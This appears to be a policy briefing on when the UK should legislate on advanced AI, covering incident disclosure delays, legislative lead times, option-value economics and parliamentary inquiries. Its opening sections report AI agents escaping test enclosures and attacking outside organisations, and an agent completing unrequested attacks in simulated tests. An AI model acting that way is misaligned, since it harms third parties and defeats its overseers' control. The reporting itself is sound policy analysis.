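| OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 16 July (the attack); 26 August (detailed reports) | 3 days; 6 weeks |
| Anthropic's models breach three organisations | From April | 30 July | Up to 3 or 4 months |
| OpenAI's agents probe government websites | Summer | By 25 September | Unclear |
| OpenAI's agent contacts an outside chatbot | 20 September | By 25 September | 5 days at most |

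Outsiders saw these warnings partly by luck. Hugging Face announced the attack four days before OpenAI concluded that its own agents had probably carried it out. If the agents had attacked a company with weaker monitoring, or one that preferred to keep quiet, the public might have heard much later. Anthropic's breaches show how long the delay could be. The September disclosure was far quicker, perhaps because journalists and politicians were by then watching closely. They may not keep watching.

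People disagree about how much the incidents reveal about AI. Some blame the tests, because the developers had asked agents to practise hacking, given them the tools and put them in enclosures they could escape, so exercises turned into real attacks. METR found that the Hugging Face attack seemed to be mainly an attempt to understand the scoring. This is consistent with their view, since the agents showed no sign of a wider plan. If they are right, better enclosures should prevent such incidents.

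Others, including Amodei, see a warning in how far the agents went beyond their task in pursuit of it. Nobody had told them to attack a real company, and hundreds joined in. On this view, repairing one enclosure won't stop more capable agents from finding other ways out. The September incident is some evidence for that, because it happened after OpenAI had spent weeks tightening its controls. A test that AISI ran in a fully simulated environment, with OpenAI's hacking safeguards switched off, is also some evidence. The Next Web reported in *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (September 2026) that Astra completed an attack nobody had requested, on targets outside its task, in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

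Both readings can be true. Careless test design explains how the agents got out, and the agents' own behaviour explains why getting out did harm. A committee has reason to worry under either reading, because the companies that made these mistakes will also run the tests on stronger models. But the summer's events also give some support to people who would wait for visible harm, since the damage was limited, the public learned of it within months, and both companies paused some of their work.

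The next warning may not look like these incidents, which came to light because they left traces in other people's systems. If a model quietly introduced a flaw into its successor's training, the only traces would be in the developer's own records, which is where the letter's concern about unchecked work applies. AI-assisted crime, by contrast, should give plenty of notice. ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre heard of more AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined.

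### Shortening the delays

A legislature can do little about how fast AI improves, but it can shorten the time before outsiders find out. After the Hugging Face attack, the Commons science committee asked ministers, in a letter published by UK Parliament, whether the reporting requirements for such incidents were adequate. The planned Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would make essential services such as hospitals and water companies report serious attacks within 24 hours. As ITPro describes it, that duty falls on the organisations under attack, so it would not require anyone to report that a developer's agents had attacked a victim in another country, or had escaped and been caught before they reached a victim.

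Four dates for each leading model would show most of the delay: when the company first used it internally, when independent testers first had access, when any serious incident occurred and when the company reported it. Publishing these dates would not disclose the kind of trade secret that Anthropic redacted. AISI plans to publish draft standards on monitoring advanced models and on openness about automated research, but compliance would be voluntary. For now, developers decide how much danger is acceptable in their own products, and outsiders often can't check whether they have kept to the limits they set.

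## How long a law takes, and what it costs to be early or late

A law's lead time is the time between a legislature's decision to act and the day the rules become enforceable. Recent technology laws have taken between one and seven years, so a warning two years before serious harm could give one legislature ample time but come too late for another.

### From six days to seven years

Nobody records the day on which a legislature makes up its mind, so this table counts from the formal proposal.

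| Law | Proposal | Became law | Enforcement | Lead time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | April 2021 | August 2024 | August 2026 | 5 years 4 months |
| EU AI Act, high-risk uses | April 2021 | August 2024 | December 2027 and August 2028 | 6 years 8 months to 7 years 4 months |
| UK Online Safety Act | March 2022 | October 2023 | March 2025 (first duties) | 3 years |
| New York's RAISE Act | March 2025 | December 2025 | January 2027 | 1 year 10 months |
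| California's SB 53 | January 2025 | September 2025 | January 2026 | 1 year |
| UK Coronavirus Act | 19 March 2020 | 25 March 2020 | 25 March 2020 (many powers) | 6 days |

Some of these laws took longer than the table suggests. British ministers set out their plans for online safety in April 2019, three years before they introduced the bill and almost six years before anyone could enforce the first duties. California's SB 53 looks quick partly because legislators had already spent much of 2024 on SB 1047.

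Legislative debate takes up only part of the time needed to bring a law into force. Parliament took 19 months over the Online Safety Bill, and Ofcom, the communications regulator, needed another 17 to write the first codes of practice and bring the first duties into force. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in about three months. The governor then negotiated changes for six months before signing it, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (April 2026). A committee that wants a faster law should therefore examine the steps that follow the final vote.

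The EU has also postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk uses such as recruitment, partly because the technical standards that companies needed were not ready. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) gives the new dates. The European Commission proposed the delay in November 2025, and it became law just over eight months later, days before the original deadline. EU institutions can evidently act quickly when they face a deadline, though changing a date is much easier than writing a new duty.

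The UK Parliament passed the Coronavirus Act in six days. Officials had already drafted much of it while planning for an influenza pandemic, the main parties agreed that the country needed it, and hospitals, courts and police forces already existed to use its powers. Ministers imposed the lockdown itself under a public health Act of 1984. Parliament could pass a law on advanced AI just as quickly in a crisis, but the law would need expert testers and a regulator, and recruiting them would take longer than six days.

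If ministers introduced the Commons business committee's AI safety and security bill in late 2027 and it moved at the Online Safety Act's pace, a regulator could enforce the first rules in late 2030. At New York's pace, the regulator could enforce them in autumn 2029.

### How many doublings fit into the EU's timetable?

The length of the software tasks AI can complete doubled about every seven months between 2019 and early 2025, and more recently about every four months.

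| From the EU's proposal in April 2021 to | Months | Doublings at 7 months | Doublings at 4 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Act's entry into force | 40 | 5.7 | 10 |
| Enforcement against general-purpose models | 64 | 9.1 | 16 |
| The first high-risk duties | 80 | 11.4 | 20 |
| The last high-risk duties | 88 | 12.6 | 22 |

Nine doublings multiply task length by about 500, and sixteen by about 65,000. Neither rate held throughout, so growth between proposal and enforcement probably lies between the two. METR's measurements for GPT-4 and Claude Mythos Preview, three years apart, imply at least eight doublings in little more than half of the EU's 64 months.

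Laws go out of date more slowly than AI benchmarks. A rule that employers must explain why a program rejected a job candidate makes sense whether the program can work for four minutes or four days. Rules about what a model can do are much more likely to become outdated as models improve.

Delay also helped the EU. The Commission's 2021 proposal contained no specific rules for general-purpose models. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, while negotiators were still working on the Act, and they added such rules. If they had finished in a year, they would have had to amend a new law or leave the most capable models out of it.

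### When does starting now pay?

Suppose a law takes L years from the decision to act until enforcement. A legislature that starts today rather than a year from now gains one extra year of protection, which begins L years from today. After that year, both choices give the same protection.

Starting now is therefore worthwhile if

p × D × s > C + V

where p is the chance that strong AI arrives in that particular year, D is the loss it would cause, s is the share of the loss that the law would prevent, C is the cost of having the law for one more year, and V is the value of what the legislature would learn by waiting.

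In an example with invented figures, the annual chance is 3%, the law would prevent 10% of the loss and cost £1 billion a year, and legislators would learn nothing by waiting. Multiplying 0.03 by 0.10 gives 0.003, so the law must guard against a loss of at least £1 billion ÷ 0.003, or about £333 billion, to be worth starting now. That is roughly a ninth of the UK's annual economic output. The 3% is within the range implied by expert surveys, whose five-year chances work out at about 1% to 4% a year.

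| Change to the example | Break-even loss |
|---|---|
| None | £333 billion |
| Chance of 1% | £1 trillion |
| Chance of 6% | £167 billion |
| Law prevents 1% of the loss | £3.3 trillion |
| Law prevents 30% of the loss | £111 billion |
| Law costs £100 million a year | £33 billion |
| Law costs £5 billion a year | £1.7 trillion |
| Waiting is worth £600 million | £533 billion |

Witnesses argue mostly about the chance, but the other inputs could easily vary more. A national law might prevent almost none of the harm from a laboratory abroad, and a licensing system might cost 50 times as much as a reporting duty. A weak law can also be as good value as a strong one. A reporting duty that cost £100 million a year and prevented only 1% of the loss would have a break-even point of £333 billion, the same as in the original example.

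Lead time matters most to people who expect strong AI soon. If strong AI has a 3% chance of arriving in any year that begins without it, the chance that it arrives in the year starting five years from now is 0.97⁵ × 0.03, or 2.6%. If the yearly chance is 30%, the result is only 5%, because strong AI will probably have arrived before then.

| Yearly risk | Chance in the protected year if the law takes 1 year | Chance if it takes 5 years | Break-even loss, 1 year | Break-even loss, 5 years |
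|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 2.9% | 2.6% | £344 billion | £388 billion |
| 30% | 21% | 5% | £48 billion | £198 billion |

Someone who thinks the risk is 3% loses little by choosing a slow and careful law. If they think it is 30%, they should want a quick law, even a rather poor one, and have much less reason to campaign for one that takes five years.

The rule treats the arrival of strong AI and the loss as one event, but serious harm might follow years later, when a late law would still help. It also omits any ordinary crime or accidents that the law would prevent in the meantime, and the possibility that developers may start to comply before anyone can force them to. Including these two effects would lower the break-even loss. But C has to include any benefits of AI that the law delays, such as new medicines, and those could be far larger than the cost of paperwork.

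The rule also compares average losses, so it treats a 1% chance of losing £300 billion the same as a certain loss of £3 billion, though most people would pay more than the average loss to insure against ruin. Human extinction has no agreed monetary value. A committee can use the rule to compare laws and identify which assumption its members disagree about, but it shouldn't expect to decide by arithmetic whether to risk everyone's lives.

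### The value of waiting

V is the hardest term to estimate. Suppose the loss is £500 billion, so that a year's protection in the first example is worth £1.5 billion. With another year of research, drafters could write a law that prevented 12% of the loss instead of 10%. Each year under the early law would therefore provide £300 million less protection (0.03 × 0.02 × £500 billion). If amending the early law took two years, V would be £600 million, and the legislature should wait, because £1.5 billion is less than £1.6 billion. If it took one year, V would be £300 million, and the legislature should start now. A legislature therefore has more reason to start early if it can amend the law quickly.

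Economists call this kind of benefit option value, or quasi-option value. The OECD describes it as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. It depends on the outcome being uncertain, the commitment being hard to reverse, and there being something to learn by waiting.

Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher developed the idea in 1974, as did Claude Henry independently. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, restates it as a choice between preserving and developing a piece of land in each of two periods. Development can't be undone, and everyone learns what it is worth at the start of the second period.

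In an invented example, development brings either a gain of £60 million or a loss of £40 million in the second period, with equal chances. The average is a gain of £10 million, so an owner who had to decide today would develop. An owner who waits can develop only if the news is good, which is worth £30 million on average (half of £60 million plus half of nothing). The option value is the difference, £20 million. The owner should develop at once only if the first period alone would bring in more than that.

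In general, option value is the average of the best choices minus the best choice on the averages:

E[max(develop, preserve)] − max(E[develop], E[preserve])

The option value of waiting can never be negative, because a person who learns something can always ignore it. Fisher shows that the same formula describes a company's decision about when to build a factory. He also points out that waiting has no option value unless the decision-maker learns something. A government that delays a bill for two years without paying for research or testing therefore gains very little.

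### Two commitments that are hard to undo

In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), Arrow and Fisher argued for caution about development and concluded that an efficient policy will generally involve some restriction of the activity. People who oppose early regulation often appeal to the value of waiting, but waiting to regulate can also be a commitment because it lets the activity continue.

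In *Optimal Timing Problems in Environmental Economics*, Pindyck (2001) compares two commitments that are hard to reverse. A policy's sunk costs, such as equipment that a power station can't return, favour waiting, while pollution that lingers for decades favours acting now. In his main example, a policy costs $2 billion and prevents damage worth $2.5 billion on average, so it passes an ordinary cost-benefit test. Waiting is still better by $87 million, because in ten years people will learn whether the damage from each ton is half or one and a half times the current estimate. When Pindyck halved the rate at which the pollution clears, from 2% to 1% a year, acting at once became better by $162 million.

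The answer also changes if the $2 billion were a running cost that stopped whenever the government repealed the policy. On Pindyck's original figures, acting now would then be better by about $165 million. This is a good reason to prefer duties that a company can stop performing, such as reporting, over rules that force it to rebuild its data centres.

Pindyck found that making future damage more uncertain, without changing its average, strengthened the case for waiting. A government that waits may avoid an unnecessary policy, and if the damage is severe, it will adopt the policy eventually anyway. However, his model assumes that a government that has waited ten years can still stop all further emissions. If people had lost control of a system more capable than themselves, a government might be unable to stop further damage.

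Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025) argue in *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* that when a harm spreads through connected systems, delay can multiply the damage, while the cost of early safeguards often grows only linearly. If a malicious program infects 100 computers and the number doubles every day, a week's delay leaves 12,800 infected, but a week of extra safety checks costs only seven times as much as one day of them. They compare acting early to closing borders in a pandemic, which works best before anyone knows how bad the disease is. The argument is good for AI-driven cyberattacks but much weaker for harms that build up slowly, such as a gradual fall in junior hiring.

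### Should AI spread slowly while people learn?

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) applies this reasoning to AI. In its model, every industry can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster but may have a disastrous flaw. If a disaster happens, some industries can't switch back, and the damage is greater if the technology has become more capable.

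In their example, the chance that the technology has a flaw starts at 20%, and a flaw would take 20 years on average to appear. Each year without one appearing makes a flaw slightly less likely. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability, the chance falls to about 8% after 20 such years and about 3% after 40. Damage ranges from one to five times an industry's output, and half the industries that have adopted the technology cannot stop using it.

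Under these assumptions, the best course is to let the least dangerous industries adopt first and the rest follow as confidence grows. Full adoption takes about 40 years if the new technology lets output grow by 2.6% a year, compared with 2% for the old one. If output grows by 3.8%, it takes almost 60. Faster progress calls for slower adoption, partly because a more capable technology does more damage when it goes wrong, and partly because a few years' delay matters relatively little when the long-run gains are enormous. If the possible damage is small compared with the benefits, faster progress is instead a reason to adopt sooner.

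In this model, companies left to themselves adopt the technology too fast because they count only their own losses. A tax set separately for each industry could correct that. If governments can't manage such a tax, Acemoglu and Lensman suggest barring the technology from the most dangerous uses until a set date and leaving other industries free to choose.

The 40 and 60 years are illustrations, and the paper advises caution in reading its conclusions. The 20% is double the higher of the two medians from AI Impacts' 2022 survey. The model also requires the new technology to grow more slowly than the 4% discount rate, so it can't describe an intelligence explosion. It covers adoption by industry but not accidents inside developers' laboratories.

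The model's most important assumption is that people learn of the flaw over time, whether or not anyone uses the technology. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, calls this "lab learning" and contrasts it with learning by doing, in which people discover harms only through real use. He finds that faster adoption is generally better if people learn by doing and can still withdraw the technology.

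Suppose AI would bring benefits of £10 billion a year but has a 40% chance of also doing £30 billion of damage a year. In the first year its average value is minus £2 billion (10 − 0.4 × 30). After that year everyone knows whether it is harmful. If society can withdraw it when it proves harmful, the second year is worth £6 billion on average (0.6 × 10), and the two years together are worth £4 billion. If society can't withdraw it, the second year is also worth minus £2 billion on average, and full adoption is a mistake.

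Gans also found that when adoption can't be reversed, learning by doing makes optimists more cautious but can persuade pessimists to try a little AI. The right speed for a committee therefore depends on the harm. Laboratory tests could not have shown how chatbots would affect pupils' homework over several years, and a school can stop using them. Testers can find out before release whether a model can break into a defended network, and nobody can take the model back once anyone can download it.

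A legislature learns more by passing a law that makes developers disclose evidence than by waiting, because the disclosures supply some of the information it needs. V is then negative, which lowers the break-even loss at which the law is worth starting.

### Ways to shorten the lead time

Parliament can put the main duties in an Act and let ministers or a regulator write the details later. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* (September 2024) recommended this for thresholds, access to models and testing methods, which change too quickly for an Act. It also advised the government not to rush its planned bill. There was still no bill 26 months later, which is more than six doublings at four months per doubling. The advice was sensible, but a government that has time to get the details right should publish a deadline, as the Institute asked it to do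 for any later bill.

Delegation saves time only if somebody writes the details promptly. The EU left much of the technical detail of its high-risk rules to standards bodies, which ran late and so delayed the duties themselves. An Act can guard against this by including a simple rule that applies until the detailed one is ready. For example, it could require developers to give testers the same access their own safety staff have until the regulator publishes a more precise rule.

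Review clauses make it safer to pass an imperfect law early. Commenting on California's plans in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, Arnold and Bernardo (2025) call updating perhaps the most important part of an AI policy. They note that the final draft of SB 1047 allowed updates to its scope only for inflation. They want reviews at regular intervals, so that companies can plan, and a competent body with enough staff to carry them out.

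An expiry date goes further, since the law ends unless the legislature renews it. That limits the harm from a mistaken law and may win over members who would reject a permanent one. It suits duties whose costs stop when the law does, but it is a poor way to fund a testing centre, because specialists won't leave good jobs for a body that may close in two years.

A government can also prepare a standby bill, a complete draft that ministers publish and consult on but don't introduce until they need it. The influenza draft partly served this purpose for the Coronavirus Act. A standby bill preserves most of the value of waiting, because nobody has to comply with it yet, and it saves months of drafting later. To be useful for AI, it would need a body ready to enforce it. AISI has the technical staff, but it would need legal powers or a regulator to work with.

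Parliament can also pass the law now and leave its strictest powers dormant until ministers activate them. Britain already has a similar law for emergencies, the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, which lets ministers make temporary regulations when an emergency has happened or is about to happen. The regulations last up to 30 days, but lapse after seven unless both Houses approve them. Ministers might use this Act against a cyberattack that was shutting down power stations, but probably not to stop a training run that could produce a dangerous model next year.

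### What Parliament gives up

Most of these methods give more power to ministers. MPs can normally only accept or reject regulations made under an Act, not amend them, and the Commons last rejected any in 1979. Ministers made the Covid lockdown regulations for England on 26 March 2020, and MPs did not vote on them until 4 May. A minister with wide powers over AI could shut down a company's research, or exempt a favoured company, long before Parliament voted on it.

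Expiry dates don't fully solve this. The Coronavirus Act set a two-year limit on most of its powers and required a Commons vote every six months, but each vote covered all the temporary provisions together. An MP who disliked one power had to accept it or vote against the whole set. An AI law could let members vote on each power separately.

Legislators can also limit what ministers may do with a delegated power. Arnold and Bernardo suggest a purpose clause, which states what the law is for and how far any update may extend it. With such a clause, a court could stop a minister from using a law about catastrophic risk to regulate ordinary chatbots. The clause has to be fairly narrow to work, so it may exclude a danger that nobody foresaw. For that reason, Kolt and colleagues think open-ended standards have notable advantages. Neither approach is clearly better for every power, but a power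 to demand information can safely be wider than a power to close a laboratory.

A standby bill weakens scrutiny least if Parliament examines it in advance. A select committee can spend months taking evidence on a published draft, question the people who would enforce it, and recommend changes while ministers can still make them. If the bill were later needed, members would have to check only what had changed, which they might manage even if they had only a week, as they did in March 2020.

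## Do legislatures act on forecasts or on incidents?

The UK Parliament passed the Coronavirus Act in six days because patients were already filling hospitals. If legislators act only when a danger is that obvious, better forecasts of strong AI won't make them act sooner. Parliament's record on AI is long enough to check this, because its committees have taken evidence on the subject since 2016. Forecasts have been enough to start inquiries and to persuade ministers to fund a testing institute, and incidents have made committees far more insistent. But by the start of December 2026, neither forecasts nor incidents had produced an Act on the most capable models.

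### Two early inquiries

The Commons Science and Technology Committee held the first of these inquiries in 2016, the year Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat one of the world's best Go players. In an AI Impacts survey that year, AI researchers gave a 50% chance of machines doing every task by 2061, and nothing in the committee's conclusions assumed an earlier date. The committee wrote about skills, bias, privacy and liability for damage done by machines. It thought it was too soon for sector-wide rules, but wanted scrutiny to begin at once and asked for a standing commission on AI at the Alan Turing Institute, the national centre for data science. Ministers never set up that commission, but in November 2017 they announced an advisory Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, which had no power over developers.

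A House of Lords committee that examined similar questions in 2018 concentrated on AI built for particular tasks, treated general AI as remote, and wrote that the real risks were "far more mundane" than popular fears suggested. It advised against a law covering AI as a whole at that stage and wanted existing regulators to deal with AI in their own fields. The government agreed, and this has more or less been British policy since.

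Both committees were reasonable given the evidence at the time, but neither set a date or condition for reviewing its advice, which was a weakness. The Lords returned to the subject in 2020 and warned against complacency. By then, however, "not yet" had become the government's settled position, and it remained so after researchers' forecasts began to change.

### Warnings of extinction in 2023

The House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee lists its next inquiry as running from 20 October 2022 to 28 May 2024. The inquiry began about six weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so ChatGPT can't have prompted the inquiry, though it surely changed what members wanted to know. In January 2023 Michael Cohen, a doctoral student at Oxford University, told the committee that AI more capable than people could kill everyone. That May, hundreds of researchers and executives signed a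 one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war.

The committee's interim report of 31 August 2023 listed this fear among twelve challenges of governing AI. *AI Governance Update*, by the law firm Bristows, says the others included bias, privacy, copyright, liability and employment. Members didn't estimate how likely extinction was. They asked for a short bill in that November's King's Speech, the government's list of planned laws, for reasons that had little to do with strong AI. The government had said it expected to give regulators a legal duty to take account of its AI principles, but only when parliamentary time allowed. According to Wiggin, another law firm, the committee feared that EU or American rules would become the default even if they worked less well, and it saw the speech as the last chance to legislate before a general election.

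The King's Speech contained no such bill. Nine days later the government replied to the committee by describing work already under way, including a central unit to monitor AI risks.

In 2023, before any AI system had caused a disaster, Rishi Sunak's government set aside £100 million for a taskforce on advanced AI, invited other governments and the leading developers to a summit at Bletchley Park, and founded the institute that is now AISI. This is the clearest British case of ministers acting on warnings about future systems. They chose funding, testing and voluntary promises, none of which needed a new law.

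The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee finished its inquiry in May 2024. It supported the field-by-field approach but said the next government should be ready to legislate quickly if any regulator lacked the necessary powers, and it asked for criteria that would trigger a decision to legislate. The committee's *We must fundamentally change the way we think about Artificial Intelligence* also called the £10 million promised to regulators "clearly insufficient". The committee wanted ministers to name any developer that had refused to give testers early access, in breach of what companies had agreed at Bletchley Park the previous November. By then its members were more concerned with whether such promises were being kept than with what AI might become.

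### The Lords' three-year outlook

In February 2024 the Lords Communications and Digital Committee had made almost the opposite criticism of the government, that its policy had become too focused on a narrow view of AI safety, according to the Society for Computers and Law's *House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee publishes report about LLMs* (2024). The committee wanted more attention to opportunities and near-term risks. Witnesses had disagreed about the risk of extinction, and the committee concluded that fears of it were exaggerated.

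Unusually, it also gave an outlook for the next three years, a period that ends in February 2027 and is now nearly over.

| What the committee expected | What had happened by early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| AI would mostly make existing crimes easier and cheaper | AI-assisted cyberattacks had risen sharply |
| A catastrophe, with thousands of British deaths and tens of billions in damage, was unlikely but possible | None |
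| An existential disaster was almost certain not to happen | None |
| Nobody had indicators that would warn of a rapid, uncontrollable rise in capabilities | METR and AISI measured several trends, but with large gaps |

The committee did well on the first three lines, but the second and third are weak tests. A peer who put the chance of catastrophe at 5% a year would still have expected an 86% chance (0.95³) of three years without one, so that outcome gives her little reason to change her mind. The committee also set the bar for catastrophe so high that the July 2026 attacks on outside companies, which AI agents carried out by themselves, fall far short of it.

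The period may also have ended just before the risk increased. In September 2026, Amodei estimated that a swarm of agents could do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage within 6 to 12 months, which points to March 2027 at the earliest. If he is right, the Lords' outlook would have been accurate for three years but given readers no warning of the risk in the fourth.

The last line of the table remains the most relevant. The committee called the lack of indicators a blind spot and asked AISI to publish an assessment of how a catastrophe might develop and what the warning signs would be. Almost three years later, AISI's directors told the Prime Minister that signs of recursive self-improvement might appear only after it had begun, according to UA.News' *British PM to create AI committee*, which relays a Politico report. There are many more measurements than in 2024, but perhaps not of the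 warning signs that would matter most.

In the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Government Response* (2024), ministers agreed that language models would bring a transformation comparable to the invention of the internet, and cited this as their reason for a "pro-innovation" approach to regulation. The Lords did not debate the Communications and Digital Committee's report until 21 November 2024, more than nine months after its publication (Parallel Parliament, *Large Language Models and Generative AI (Communications and Digital Committee Report)*, 2024).

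The House of Lords committee report *Large Language Models and Generative AI* (2024) recommended monitoring forecast dangers but called for prompt action on copyright, where writers and artists were already complaining that developers had used their work without permission. It said the government "cannot sit on its hands for the next decade" while courts resolved the matter.

### The bill that Labour promised

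Labour's manifesto for the July 2024 election promised binding regulation of the few companies that develop the most powerful models. Nobody could point to a disaster that such a law would have prevented, so Labour was promising to legislate on a forecast. In its first King's Speech, the new government said it would "seek to establish the appropriate legislation" but named no bill.

Ministers were firmer on 10 January 2025, when they promised the Commons science committee that they would soon consult on such a law, SCL reported. Three days later they published a plan to expand the use of AI across the economy. At the end of that month, Kyle (2025), then the technology secretary, sent the committee's chair the first full *International AI Safety Report*. His covering letter opened with the "bold new AI blueprint to accelerate growth".

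The consultation was repeatedly delayed. In evidence published by UK Parliament, a witness to a later inquiry reported a rumour that ministers had pushed it into the following year. The witness also said the government had described the bill's scope as "tomorrow's models, not today's", and complained that such a law would do nothing about ChatGPT. That scope may help explain why the bill was so easy to postpone. Models that don't exist yet have no victims who can lobby their MPs for a law, as people humiliated by deepfakes can.

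In a Commons debate in December 2025, Iqbal Mohamed MP argued that regulators can audit a service that people provide but have no equivalent means of enforcement when an AI tool provides it (Parallel Parliament, 2025). In June 2026, a peer said that the Pope, the Archbishop of Canterbury, the head of MI5, the founders of Anthropic and military chiefs had joined the call for action (Parallel Parliament, 2026). The peer said ministers were delivering a law on cybersecurity but had "hesitated" to do the same for AI safety, partly for fear of impeding growth.

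That was five weeks before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. Britain still had no bill by then, so warnings from eminent people are probably not enough to produce one.

### A human rights inquiry that began before the incidents

On 14 September 2026 the Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a dedicated AI bill and a new regulator. The timing makes this look like a response to recent events. AI agents had broken into several organisations over the summer, and two days before the committee's call, Amodei had asked the industry to slow down. Mondaq's summary of the committee's work, *What Should AI Regulation Look Like*, uses the OpenAI incident to illustrate the risk of AI systems that ignore instructions.

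The dates are evidence against that reading. The committee began its inquiry in July 2025, held ten hearings and received more than 70 written submissions (Joint Committee on Human Rights, *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI*, 2026). At its last hearing, on 25 February 2026, members questioned the AI minister and executives from Meta and Microsoft on subjects including existential risk (Computer Weekly, *Transnational AI regulation needed to protect human rights in the UK*). The committee had therefore finished gathering the evidence for its recommendations more than four months before the Hugging Face attack. It added only that many later developments had illustrated the importance of the subject.

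The main evidence before the Joint Committee on Human Rights concerned harm that was already happening. Witnesses described sexualised deepfakes of women and girls, software that profiles prisoners in ways that harm ethnic minorities most, and systems that flag workers for discipline without good cause. Not everyone thought a new law was needed. The Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data protection law, told members that it did not consider the challenges "insurmountable under the current legislation", according to Mondaq's *Joint Committee On Human Rights Publishes Report On The Regulation Of AI*.

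The committee disagreed. It found that existing law mostly applies to whoever uses an AI system, although the developer is often better placed to prevent the harm. It also found that regulators can't test a system before release or block it. Its proposed bill would set heavier duties for riskier systems and prohibit some things. Mondaq reports that these include developing very powerful systems such as AGI and superintelligence, and that the details will follow a public consultation.

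That proposal goes well beyond prisoner profiling. The committee used present harms to argue for a law, then extended the proposed law to cover a future harm. Its chair, Alex Sobel, had introduced his bill to ban superintelligence six days earlier, so his own convictions may partly explain the proposal's breadth. He told reporters that protection "cannot wait until (these) human rights risks become reality", according to LBC's *UK 'ill-equipped' to prevent 'serious human rights threats' of AI*.

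The government published its reply on 20 November, six days after the two-month deadline. According to the Society for Computers and Law's *This week's Tech-law round-up*, it did not commit to a bill or a statutory oversight body, and would not put AISI on a legal footing. It promised to keep the existing framework under review.

### The business committee changes subject

On 8 July 2026, three days before the Hugging Face attack began, the Commons Business and Trade Committee questioned three ministers at the final hearing of an inquiry into AI, business and the future of the workforce. On 13 October the same committee, renamed but under the same chair, opened an inquiry into whether AI was safe.

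Former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic, who said they had left over safety concerns, gave evidence first. Members then put this evidence to representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind, and heard last from AISI and senior officials. The chair, Liam Byrne, said afterwards that the officials had admitted the government "has still not decided how or when it will act" (Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks*, 2026). Five days earlier, Breese's *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (2026) had similarly reported that the government was struggling to agree how far rules should go and which risks they should address.

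The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published *Guardrails for growth: AI safety and security* on 18 November 2026, 36 days after that hearing. The human rights inquiry had taken 14 months. In *Guardrails for growth*, members from three parties identified ten gaps in British safeguards, which fall roughly into four groups.

| What Britain lacks | Gaps the committee listed |
|---|---|
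| Agreed limits | Definitions of acceptable harm and risk thresholds |
| Reliable information | Legal powers of access to models; independent checks on developers' safety claims; compulsory incident reporting; protection for whistleblowers |
| Control before harm occurs | Rules on training, containment and internal use; safety evidence before release; a power to stop a developer; safeguards for releases that nobody can reverse |
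| Remedies afterwards | Liability and redress |

To close these gaps, the committee asked for its AI safety and security bill and a new regulator that could pause training, block a release or suspend a service whose risks nobody could control. Members also wanted a general duty on developers to prevent harm, a set of digital rights, criminal penalties for misuse and an international convention. They thought none of these would be enough alone.

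The committee had heard developers promise not to release unsafe models. But the Society for Computers and Law notes in its account of the evidence that each company sets its own safety standard and judges whether it has met it. The committee thought ministers should decide which risks society accepts and answer to Parliament for the decision.

The committee reasoned that AI could make the economy up to £400 billion larger after ten years, but only if people trust it enough to use it, and that recent incidents had damaged their trust. This was a shrewd argument to make to a government that had put growth first. The committee's summary of it gives no date for strong AI, and the case for the bill holds even if strong AI is decades away. However, the £400 billion is the top of a range, and the summary doesn't show how much of it depends on trust rather than on the slow reorganisation of firms.

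### A new clause in the cyber bill

In October, while committees were asking for an AI bill, the government instead proposed adding a clause to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which it had announced in July 2024, weeks after a cyberattack disrupted London hospitals. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, explains that if an energy company or a data centre relied on an AI model, the model's developer could count as a critical supplier, wherever it was based. Ministers could then inspect the developer, test its systems or make it carry out tests, and penalise it for refusing.

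Smith, who opposes the clause, objected that the government had produced it at the last substantive stage for amendments, leaving members about a day to examine it. That is a fair complaint about a power this broad. She also argued that British companies depend on foreign models and may get them later if the rules are onerous. She cited GovAI research that found developers had delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in Britain and 11% in the EU, compared with the United States.

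This was probably the closest ministers had come to legislating on advanced AI, and it came in a bill about cyberattacks, a harm Britain already knew well. A power that applies only when an essential service uses a model would still not cover a developer that keeps its most dangerous model in-house.

### Burnham before the Liaison Committee

The Liaison Committee, made up of the chairs of the other select committees, is best known for questioning the Prime Minister. Andy Burnham first appeared before it on 30 November 2026. He read out passages from AISI's letter of the previous day and told members that AI was at a "tipping point where it could tip into a technology that creates significant harm", according to LBC's *Burnham warns AI could cause ‘significant harm’ without new rules*.

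He announced a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, and four principles he wants G20 countries to adopt. Under these principles, people should be able to keep AI under control and step in when it goes wrong, developers should disclose risks and report incidents quickly, independent experts should be able to check developers' work, and AI should serve good ends and stay out of the hands of criminals. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* adds that AISI will publish proposed international standards before the next G20 meeting in Miami.

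Members asked whether there would be an AI bill. Burnham indicated that common international principles should come first, and the government has set no timetable for a bill, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). Burnham accepted that the cyber bill doesn't fully deal with the wider problems of AI.

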